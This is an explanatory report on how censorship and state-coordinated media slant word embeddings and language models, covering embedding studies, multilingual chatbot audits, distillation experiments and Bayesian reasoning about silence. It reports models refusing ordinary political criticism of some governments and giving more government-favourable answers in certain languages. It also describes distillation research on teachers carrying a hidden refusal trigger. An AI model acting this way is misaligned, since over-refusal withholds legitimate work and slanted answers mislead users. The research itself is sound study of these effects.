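For example, the Baidu Baike version of the naive Bayes classifier labelled as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too. It labelled a headline about "Communist tyranny" in the Korean War as positive. The Wikipedia version got both right, but it also made mistakes, such as labelling as positive a headline that blamed freedom for cancel culture.

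The shifts are small, and TextCNN, the most accurate kind of classifier, shows the fewest. With it, the slant against freedom, democracy and collective action is too small to distinguish from chance, but the slant in favour of the Party and its heroes remains. Unexpectedly, the two simpler classifiers rated surveillance more negatively with Baidu Baike's embeddings. The experiment suggests that a slant in an encyclopedia can survive in software built on it, and that better software may remove part of the slant.

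An accuracy score would not have revealed any of this, because accuracy measures how many mistakes a classifier makes, not which direction they lean. A developer who tested only on everyday news might even have chosen the most slanted source, the Party's *People's Daily*. Yang and Roberts set aside a fifth of the general training headlines to check the TextCNN classifiers as they trained. On those headlines, with neutral ones excluded, the classifiers using *People's Daily* embeddings were the most accurate, at 92.64%, against 90.29% for Baidu Baike and 89.65% for Wikipedia. On the political headlines, with neutral ones included, they were the least accurate, at 58.55%, against 61.71% for Baidu Baike and 60.89% for Wikipedia.

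### Dissidents and other rare names

Yang and Roberts got contradictory results for the 18 people in the study whom the Party denounces, such as activists and dissidents. When they compared Baidu Baike with Wikipedia, the effect size was −0.91 with one list of positive and negative words and +0.50 with the other. Taken at face value, +0.50 would mean that these people's names are more closely associated with positive words in the censored encyclopedia than in the open one.

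Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people. They used Google to count the pages on each site that linked to each person, and Wikipedia had more for two thirds of them, despite being far smaller. When a name appears only a few times, its embedding depends on a handful of sentences, so a passing mention in a list of graduates could change it a lot.

Rarity may also bias scores in a particular direction. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and scored how much closer typically White names were to pleasant words than typically Black names were. The scores correlated with local measures of racial prejudice, but every correlation lost significance once the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared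 relative to White names. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. A rare name therefore tends to end up closer to negative words, even if nobody has written anything negative about people with that name.

The same problem could affect terms other than the dissidents' names. The Party's name must be among the most common terms in its own newspaper, which by this mechanism would raise its score whatever the articles said. If "democracy" is rarer in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, that alone could lower its score. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) likewise found that changing how often words appear can substantially shift bias scores even when co-occurrence patterns stay the same. Van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring word frequencies and controlling for them. Without that step, it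 is unclear how much of the Party's +1.05 score reflects praise rather than repetition.

Word frequency complicates the comparison, but it can also be evidence of censorship. If a censor deletes most mentions of a dissident, the name becomes rare, and the lower score that results is still due to censorship. It would be wrong to conclude from that score that Baidu Baike portrays the dissident negatively when it hardly mentions him.

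### Words that disappear from the comparison

A name that the censor removes completely has no score. Word2Vec gives numbers only to words that appear a minimum number of times. Li, Zhao and colleagues report a cutoff of 50, but the cutoff is 10 in a copy of the release notes for their embeddings on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Suppose Marovia's censors left only five mentions of the woman who led the Lantern March. Under either cutoff, an embedding learned from the Marovian corpus would have no entry for her name.

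Yang and Roberts could compare only words that had vectors in both embeddings, so they dropped the rest. This removed six target words from the comparison of Baidu Baike with Wikipedia and five from the comparison with the *People's Daily*. The method therefore works best on words that censors allow but present with a slant, and works poorly on words they make rare. It cannot detect the censorship of words they erase entirely, because those words do not affect the average for their category.

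The headline test has the same limitation, because the researchers dropped any word without an embedding before they averaged a headline's words. If a headline reported the arrest of a dissident erased from the training data, a classifier would label it using "arrest", "police" and the other remaining words, and its output would not show that the name had been skipped.

The missing words could be evidence of censorship, and anyone with both embeddings can list the words that appear in only one, but the list would be enormous. Li, Zhao and colleagues counted about 5.4 million distinct words in Baidu Baike and 2.1 million in Wikipedia, so at least 3.3 million words appear in Baidu Baike but not in Wikipedia. Most of them are presumably there because Baidu Baike is the larger corpus. A few censored names missing from Baidu Baike would be hard to distinguish from film titles and villages that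 are missing only because nobody had written about them there.

### Was it the censorship?

Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot rule out other differences between the encyclopedias as an explanation for their results. The two have different writers and readers, and the Baidu Baike corpus contained 745 million words and word-like units, against Wikipedia's 223 million. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the Baidu Baike embeddings did better on analogy questions (such as which city is to one country as Paris is to France), and they attribute this to the larger corpus. Some of the gap in political scores could therefore come from noisier Wikipedia embeddings.

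Encyclopedias can also differ politically without any censor. *Identifying biases in politically biased Wikis through word embeddings* (Knoche, Popović and colleagues, 2019) applied the association score to wikis with different ideologies. According to a summary in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022), the wikis had similar biases about gender, race and religion, but of different strengths. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to compare 1,394 pairs of articles on politicians from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model Grok. By the models' judgments, Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and Wikipedia favoured social liberals. A researcher who finds a political difference between two corpora therefore needs other evidence to show that censorship caused it.

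For Baidu Baike, that other evidence is good. Its rules on sources and its blocked entries are documented, and the gaps mostly run in the direction that Chinese propaganda would predict. A cleaner experiment would take one corpus, remove the documents a censor would remove, and train the embedding again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) did something close to this for gender and other stereotypes in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Retraining after each removal would have taken too much computation, so they developed a way to estimate how much removing a given document would change the measured bias. They then removed the documents with the largest estimated effect and retrained to check the estimates. In one case, removing less than 1% of the documents cut the bias's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11.

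So deleting a few well-chosen documents can be enough to change an association score a lot. A censor chooses documents for their politics, not their effect on an embedding, so the same number of deletions would probably change the score less. But the result makes it more plausible that censorship could explain gaps like those between the encyclopedias.

There seems to be no direct replication of the 2021 comparison. The closest follow-up is *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), in which Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. It was right on 99.98% of articles it had not seen. That accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects censorship, because it may have learned each site's house style. They therefore also tested it on news, where it classified 93% of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored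 and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. Something it learned from the encyclopedias carried over to news, though the *Times* and Chinese state media differ in style as well as in censorship.

Ahmed and colleagues also used embeddings, but trained them on chatbots' answers. They asked seven models about sensitive subjects in simplified and traditional characters, then measured how close each subject was to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. They expected censorship to make the answers in simplified characters less opinionated, and those answers were less opinionated for GPT-4o and two Claude models. They repeated the test with 491 harmless nouns, a check that the 2021 study lacked. The two Claude models showed a significant difference there too, so GPT-4o was the only model whose difference was specific to sensitive subjects.

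## What state-controlled text does to language models

A chatbot may not repeat a slant found in a word embedding, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot to check whether it does. In May 2026, Waight and colleagues published six linked studies in *Nature* that work around this limitation. Five trace Chinese state-coordinated media from a public web corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. The sixth looks for the same effect in 37 other countries.

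### Official wording in a web corpus

Waight's team first measured how much state-coordinated text a typical web corpus contains. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million web documents, for matches to two collections of articles. The first held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

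To compare two documents, the researchers counted every run of five consecutive words in each and computed the cosine similarity of the counts. If two documents each contain 100 different runs and share 20 of them, the similarity is 20/√(100 × 100) = 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants read sample pairs to check the cut-off. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant thought 85.6% showed copying, from each other or a common source, and the other thought 94.8% did.

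About 3.1 million of the Chinese pages in this corpus, or 1.64%, share substantial wording with text that the state scripted or selected. The rate was roughly the same for pages that mentioned football or the weather, but for pages that named political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

Most of these pages share passages with the official articles rather than reprinting them in full, and just 12.2% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think the more likely cause of the matches is that standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every state outlet by web address would therefore still collect most of the matching pages. A match also doesn't show the writer's attitude, since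 a critic who quotes a script at length would match too.

The study's best-known figure is that matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison is lopsided because it counts copied passages of state text but, for Wikipedia, only pages on its own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording by the same method, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

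### Completing official phrases from memory

Commercial developers may filter out text that CulturaX keeps, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in the models themselves. Language models memorize a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times, and can reproduce it when given the opening words.

Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 20-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated articles and the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web text. Many of the state phrases are strings of slogans about Xi Jinping Thought and the "four consciousnesses". Many of the web phrases are disclaimers, such as the notice under a reposted article that the site does not endorse its views. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted the phrase as memorized if changing fewer than 40% of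 the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as large as for the web phrases. These figures can't show how much state media the models saw or retained, because the researchers chose the phrases that a model was most likely to memorize.

To check whether a model could finish a slogan without having read it, the researchers estimated how predictable the wording of each phrase was. They found the state phrases less predictable than the web phrases. The models could also have learned slogans from foreign books that quote them, but such books are a less likely source for whole passages. The models also reproduced some three-sentence extracts that the researchers chose at random from articles many newspapers had carried.

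The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, its authors explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The team therefore repeated the main tests on newer models and published the results on a companion website. The site's *Memorization Evidence* page covers ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports higher memorization rates for newer and larger models.

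Part of that rise may come from changes in the method. The scoring used to check only the beginning of a reply, and now it accepts the right words anywhere. The researchers rescored the old replies the same way, but the old models had been limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) while the new ones could write 256, and a longer reply has more chances to contain a match.

### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

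A model can memorize a slogan without its output about the government changing. For the third study, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Its training data contained very little Chinese text, and so little or no Chinese state media. They made three versions of the model, continuing the pretraining of each on 64,000 Chinese documents of a different kind.

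The researchers trained one version of the model on news scripted by the government. They trained the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media that were similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, after removing pages that resembled state-coordinated media. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents and gave every copy the same post-training in English so that it could answer questions.

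Each copy answered 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the retrained copy's answer about half the time. It chose that answer almost 80% of the time when the copy had been trained on 6,400 scripted articles.

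All three kinds of text made the model more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, then unscripted state media, then ordinary web pages. The paper illustrates the differences with answers to one question, summarized here.

| Extra training text (64,000 documents) | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
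| Unscripted state media | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

The web pages help test whether any Chinese training would shift a model, since Chinese text in general may be more favorable to the Chinese government than English text is. Results from the third version suggest that it would. But scripted articles shifted the model further than unscripted articles on similar subjects from the same years, which a general difference between the languages can't explain.

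The web pages are not a neutral baseline either, because people wrote many of them under censorship. The researchers could not restore what censors had deleted or what writers had chosen not to say, so the experiment measures the effect of flooding but not of removal.

The experiment also exaggerates the influence of state media by training Llama on the scripted articles after nearly everything else, since later training text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, such articles would be scattered among trillions of words. The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, however small the difference. The experiment shows that state text can shift a model's answers in this direction, but not how far it has shifted those of GPT or Claude.

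The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, the same order as their token overlap with simplified Chinese. English answers changed as well. If commercial models have learned from the same material, they should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, which outsiders can test.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

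In November 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, 70 about China and 191 about other subjects. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results. They translated each answer into the other language, so that readers could compare each pair in one language and not easily tell which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants then picked the answer that reflected better on its subject.

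For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For the other questions they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Waight and colleagues extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. On China, the judges preferred the Chinese-prompted answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. A judge might share the bias it measures, especially since Claude Opus judged the Claude models and GPT-4o judged the GPT models. However, correcting the scores with a sample of human labels barely changed them.

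Answers about Britain and the United States were not clearly more favourable in either language, so the models are not simply more polite about all governments in Chinese. But answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese, for some models by a wide margin. This fits the idea that the models learned from a press that treats both countries as friends. It fits less well with the idea that developers adjusted the Chinese answers to please Chinese users, since those users have no obvious reason to want praise for North Korea.

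Researchers' questions may not resemble what people actually ask, so the fifth study used 822 real prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The commercial models again answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of the political conversations in WildChat, half the users asked ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a work document. A slanted answer to such a request can end up in text that carries the user's name.

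Neither study can show what causes the gap. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English do, and a model could learn that difference from their writing even if the government scripted none of it. The Llama experiment makes this less convincing as a full explanation, but it can't rule out that differences in opinion account for much of the gap.

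The gap persists in models newer than those in the paper. *Model Audit*, on the companion website, reports the 828-question test on nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, with a panel of six models as judges. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese. The new analysis leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. That removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results for those two models cover a narrower set of questions.

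DeepSeek V4 Pro had a surprisingly small gap. The judges preferred its Chinese answer only 59% of the time, because its English answers already describe China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". A model can have a small gap because it has no slant or because it has the same heavy slant in both languages, so *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer.

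### Countries with a language of their own

If state media cause the gap in Chinese, a similar gap should appear in the languages of other countries where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues looked for languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, because that country's press probably supplies much of the text about its politics. Turkmen qualifies, but Spanish and Arabic do not. They chose 37 countries, asked models roughly 134 questions about each in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

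The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its national language tended to favour the government, compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were similar in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were, if anything, less favourable in the national language.

This is a correlation across a few dozen countries. Countries that control the press may also be poorer or have less text online, and models write some of their languages badly. The researchers partly addressed this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear there, so a tendency to be more flattering in languages the models know less well can't fully explain it. The original pattern also held when they compared against Spanish instead of English, and against Chinese for every model except Claude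 Sonnet.

*Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship in newer models. Excluding refusals affects some of them much more than others, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%.

The mechanism doesn't depend on deception. In a smaller study of public health advice, the researchers examined 41 vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries and found signs that this guidance influences models too. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes heavily on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. Both health ministries and propaganda departments can meet these conditions.

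### Other explanations for the gap

Waight and colleagues argue that training on state-influenced text accounts for all six results, though they accept that no single study would be enough on its own. Each result could have a different explanation. Foreign books could have supplied the slogans, Chinese public opinion could explain the gap between Chinese and English, and something correlated with press control could explain the pattern across countries. But these explanations would all have to be true at once, and none of them explains why scripted articles had a larger effect on Llama than similar unscripted ones.

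Their argument that state media have some influence is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much. Public opinion is hard to separate from state control because the people who write ordinary web pages have often spent their lives reading the official press. The companies' post-training could also differ between languages, and outsiders can't see what it contains.

American models also treat governments differently, and slanted news may not be the reason. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. The Board asked ten models to write political criticism of ten countries, five with restrictive speech laws and five with freer ones. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests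 for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump.

When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the king of Thailand or Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch, even though the testers were in Australia. A model could learn about those laws from a free press and still apply them where they have no force.

For Chinese models the causes are just as hard to separate. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that these models were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests that could mobilize people, even peacefully and in support of the government. The second pattern closely resembles a censor's fear of crowds, but the experiments could not show which stage of development caused it.

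### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can also train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, a method called distillation. American companies often use open Chinese models as teachers because they are capable and cheap, and US officials worry that the students will learn the Chinese government's censorship along with the teachers' skills.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported on an experiment in which a model trained on a Chinese model's answers did not inherit its censorship. In August 2026 the Swedish news site Realtid published an article that drew on Semafor's but reported the opposite. *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship leaks into American AI"; Staunstrup, 2026) said that a model can inherit the censorship just by training on such answers.

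Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) ran the original study, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models, though none made with Chinese teachers. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they ran on their own machines so that no outside provider could filter its answers. They trained the student, an American model called GPT-OSS-120B, on DeepSeek's answers to financial reasoning problems. As a control, they trained another copy of the student on its own corrected answers.

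They then asked each model 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a topic that is sensitive in China with a similar event elsewhere. One pair matched the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. DeepSeek blamed the Chinese famine on bad weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll, but when asked about the Ukrainian famine, it named Stalin and estimated three to five million dead. Comparing the answers helps show whether a model avoids grim subjects in general or China's in particular.

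Four models from four American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores for the 76 pairs on core political topics. Yu and colleagues calculated the gap pair by pair, so it can be slightly larger or smaller than the difference between the columns.

| Model | Questions sensitive in China | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
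| GPT-OSS-120B, unchanged | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The other 76 pairs concerned politically important economic events, such as a freeze on withdrawals from village banks in Henan province. With those pairs included, DeepSeek's gap was +32.02, while the three versions of the American model ranged from +2.58 to +3.94. Training on DeepSeek's answers made no statistically significant difference.

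This is good evidence that a company can use DeepSeek to train a model in finance without the model picking up DeepSeek's political censorship. It is weaker evidence about distillation in general, because a student model trained on financial problems sees few, if any, examples of DeepSeek evading questions about Tiananmen, so any censorship would have had to transfer through text on other subjects.

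Such transfer is possible, but apparently only between closely related models. Anthropic's alignment blog describes research on "subliminal learning," in which a student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, but only when the two shared a base model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have different base models, so Yu and colleagues got the result one would expect from this research. A student built on DeepSeek's own base model would be a more demanding test.

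The method of distillation also affects what a student model inherits from its teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on their logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, could inherit substantially more. A student that sees only finished answers rarely encounters a refusal that depends on an unusual trigger, while logits carry more information about what the teacher would otherwise have done.

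A model trained on another model's output might well learn refusals if that output contained them. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training models from Meta's Llama family and the Chinese Qwen family on about 800,000 samples from its R1 model. *R1dacted* (2025) gives an example in which one of the six responded to a question that mentioned Tiananmen Square by saying that it was DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company. The reply, or at least the name in it, seems to come from R1. But a single example can't establish where the refusal came from, particularly if the model was one of the four built on Qwen, which may have had restrictions of its own.

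Even if the finance student had learned to refuse, it would still have had the facts, because GPT-OSS-120B had information about the Great Leap Forward before it was trained on any of DeepSeek's answers.

### Slant in the answers, not awareness of it

All these experiments measure how models describe governments and events, not whether a model can recognize that its sources were slanted. When a judge has to pick the more favourable of two answers, an answer that calls China a democracy may well beat a harsher one, and so may an answer that attributes that claim to the Communist Party. The verdict would then be the same with or without the attribution, which is crucial to the question of recognition because it tells the user whose opinion the claim is.

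The judges also had the advantage of seeing two answers side by side. A chatbot that answers a question in Chinese cannot compare that answer with its English one unless somebody supplies the English one.

The Llama experiment could come closer to testing awareness, because it produced copies of one model that differ only in the Chinese text used in the last stage of training. A researcher could ask each copy how one-sided its sources on Chinese politics were. If the copy trained on scripted news rated its sources as more one-sided than the copy trained on ordinary web pages did, that would be some evidence that it could recognize the flooding. Waight and colleagues asked the copies about China's leaders and institutions, and scored only how favourable the answers were.

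## What a silence can tell a reasoner

People often learn something from not hearing about an event. Suppose a New Yorker overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She has seen nothing about it in the news, and she thinks she would have heard by now if it were true, so she dismisses the rumour without looking it up.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this inference in his 2010 book *Relying on Others*. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, an article that applies his account to journalism and supplies the Canadian example, lists the five conditions that he thinks make the inference reliable:

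1. Some person or organisation is disposed to report on such matters.
2. That source reliably finds out about them and publishes what it finds.
3. Enough time has passed for a report to appear.
4. The reasoner has come across no report.
5. The reasoner would have come across a report if there had been one.

Censorship breaks the second condition, and the reasoner may not be able to tell. In another of the article's examples, a white factory worker in 1980s Detroit hears that the police routinely stop Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him. He reasons just as the New Yorker does, but unlike her newspaper's coverage of wars, his newspaper's coverage of this subject is unreliable. This fits the central claim of Goldberg's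 book. Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* describes that claim as the view that the reliability of a belief based on someone's word depends partly on the thinking that produced the testimony, not only on the hearer's thinking.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, defend a qualified version of the claim that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If a source supplies evidence for nearly all true claims in some field and for few false ones, a lack of good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it. They also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that news has to spread beyond whoever first discovers it. A march that one local reporter witnessed doesn't help a distant reader unless another paper picked up the story.

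A language model has extra trouble with the last two conditions because it can establish only that it produces nothing about an event when asked. It may have been trained on a report of the event and retained none of it.

### A worked example

How much a silence should change a belief depends on how likely the silence was. Suppose a reasoner hears a rumour that police broke up a march in Oresk, the invented Marovian city. Before checking any source, the reasoner gives the rumour a probability of 0.3, called the prior. If the event happened, an open corpus mentions it with probability 0.95 and a censored corpus with probability 0.02. If it did not happen, neither mentions it.

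The reasoner thinks censorship is as likely as not and finds no mention of the march. Out of 2,000 rumours like this one, half would be checked against open corpora and half against censored ones. Three in ten are true, so each half contains 300 true rumours. The open corpora mention 285 of theirs and miss 15, while the censored corpora mention 6 and miss 294. Neither kind mentions any of the 1,400 false rumours. Of the 1,709 unmentioned rumours, 309 are true, so the probability that the march happened is 309/1,709, or about 0.18.

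Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any degree of suspicion. If *c* is the probability that the corpus is censored, and *s* is the probability of silence if the event happened, then

$$s = 0.98c + 0.05(1-c), \qquad P(\text{event} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.3s}{0.3s + 0.7}$$

| Probability of censorship | Probability of silence if the event happened | Probability of the event, given silence |
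|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.887 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.98 | just under 0.30 |

A reasoner who rules out censorship can nearly dismiss the rumour. As the reasoner's suspicion of censorship grows, silence becomes weaker evidence against the march, and the probability that it happened climbs back towards 0.3. It never goes above 0.3, because silence is certain if there was no march and so can't be more likely if there was one. This is true even if the government censors only when it has something to hide. It is therefore a mistake to argue that the march must have happened because the papers ignored it, however bad the censorship is.

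In the fourth of the model answers described earlier, the reasoner did conclude that a large march was more likely than it would otherwise have thought, because April's football results were missing too. Suppose the chance of finding neither football results nor any mention of a march for a given month is 20% if the march took place and 2% if it did not. The probability of the march then rises from 0.3 to 0.81. This increase depends on the missing football results, so a reasoner who has noticed only the lack of any mention of a march would not be justified in drawing the same conclusion.

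### One silence and ten

The same silence is also evidence about whether the corpus is censored. A censored corpus is silent about a rumour of this kind with probability 0.994, because 70% of the rumours are false and it omits nearly all the true ones. An open corpus is silent with probability 0.715. The likelihood ratio, 0.994/0.715 = 1.39, measures how strongly the silence favours censorship. A reasoner who initially thought censorship was 50% likely should raise that to 58%.

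Ten silences about separate events are much stronger evidence than one. Their ratios multiply, and 1.39 to the tenth power is about 27. Someone who started at 50% would be about 96% sure of censorship, but someone who started at 1% would only reach 21%.

The figure of 27 to 1 depends on several assumptions. The events must be independent, so that learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the others. Each must have the same prior and the same chances of a mention. Censorship must also cover all ten subjects or none, but a real censor with a list of forbidden topics might suppress only some of them.

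Whether the silences are independent matters most. If the ten silences come from ten newspapers that did not mention the same march, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.35, because the simplest explanation for all ten is that there was no march. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, makes a similar point about reports with an example borrowed from Wittgenstein, in which a person who reads a headline in a stack of identical newspapers should not believe it more with every copy.

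The reasoner must also choose the events before checking for silences. An open corpus does not mention 71.5% of rumours like these, so someone who checks fourteen can expect to find ten silences without any censorship. The reasoner must count mentions as well as silences. With a censor this thorough, one clear mention favours an open corpus by 47.5 to 1, which is enough to outweigh nine silences.

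Poor memory weakens the evidence further. If a model trained on an open corpus could recall only 40% of such events instead of 95%, ten silences would favour censorship by only about 3.4 to 1. A model's recall of obscure provincial protests is probably closer to 40% than to 95%.

Silence is more informative when the event almost certainly took place. If a dissident's trial opened in Oresk, there was very probably a verdict. With a prior of 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, one missing verdict favours censorship by about 16 to 1. A reasoner looking for censorship should therefore ask about events that almost certainly happened and that an open press would have reported.

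### When the silent party could have spoken

In the worked example, nobody had a reason to write about a march that never happened. But a government falsely accused of beating marchers may be able to prove its innocence. Economists who study disclosure have shown that in such cases a reader can sometimes treat silence as evidence against the party that stays silent.

Suppose Marovia's interior ministry counts the injured after every march. It must publish either the true figure or nothing, and readers know this. The figure is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20 or 30. If readers took silence to mean the average, 15, the ministry would publish whenever the figure was 0 or 10, because silence would make the figure look higher than it was. Readers would then realise that silence meant 20 or 30, so the ministry would publish 20 as well, and silence would come to mean 30. Economists call this unravelling.

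The argument stops early if the ministry might have nothing to publish. Suppose that half the time nobody counts the injured, and readers can't tell when. The ministry still publishes counts of 0 and 10, but it can now hide 20 and 30, because readers may think there was no count. A careful reader who sees no figure should expect about 18 injured. The argument also fails if the ministry can lie without being caught, or if readers don't ask why it published nothing.

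Silence of this kind can raise the probability of an event above its prior. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that police injured marchers. If they did, the ministry publishes nothing, and if they did not, there is a 0.8 chance that it publishes a medical report showing no injuries. Silence then raises the probability of injuries to 0.68.

A reasoner therefore needs to know who is silent and whether they were free to speak. Marovia's newspapers were forbidden to write about the march, so their silence reveals nothing about what their reporters knew. But the ministry was free to publish, and if it releases casualty figures within a day of every flood and train crash, the missing figures for the march are worth noticing. A model trained only on the official press could in principle notice that they are missing.

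### Why the cause of a gap is hard to establish

Statisticians face the same problem whenever part of a dataset is missing. Their standard classification of missing data comes from Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction, explains the three categories using the example of a weighing scale.

If the scale's batteries run out, the lost weights are missing completely at random, since every object had the same chance of going unrecorded. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and somebody noted which surface each object stood on, the weights are missing at random. The name is confusing because the failures do follow a pattern, but the pattern depends only on the recorded surface. If the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random, because whether a weight is missing depends on the weight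 itself. The average of the recorded weights is then too low.

If a fire destroys a random shelf of a newspaper archive, the lost papers are missing completely at random. If libraries scanned fewer papers from the provinces than from the capital, and the reasoner knows where each paper came from, the unscanned papers may be missing at random. If a censor deletes a report because it describes police violence, the report is missing not at random.

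Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. A Bayesian may do so if the data are missing at random and the quantities governing the removal are distinct from the ones under study. Political censorship violates the first condition by design. If censors remove reports of violence, an analyst who averages the surviving reports will conclude that Marovia's police were less violent than they were.

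The surviving data alone can't show which kind of loss occurred. Suppose a permit office lists 100 marches, and newspaper reports survive for 60. Of those, 54 describe peaceful marches and 6 describe police violence. Damp may have destroyed the other 40 reports at random, in which case about 4 of them would have described police violence. Or a censor may have removed all 40 because they described police violence. Both explanations fit the surviving reports, but the first implies about 10 marches with police violence and the second implies 46.

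Patterns in the gaps can help a little. If most of the missing reports concern the capital, the loss probably wasn't completely random. But either a fire in the capital's archive or a censor's interest in the capital could explain it.

The reasoner can still limit how many of the marches could have been violent. At least 6 were, since reports of 6 survive, and at most 46 were, since 54 were peaceful. This range holds whatever removed the other reports, as long as the surviving ones are accurate. It is wide because the reasoner assumes nothing about why reports are missing.

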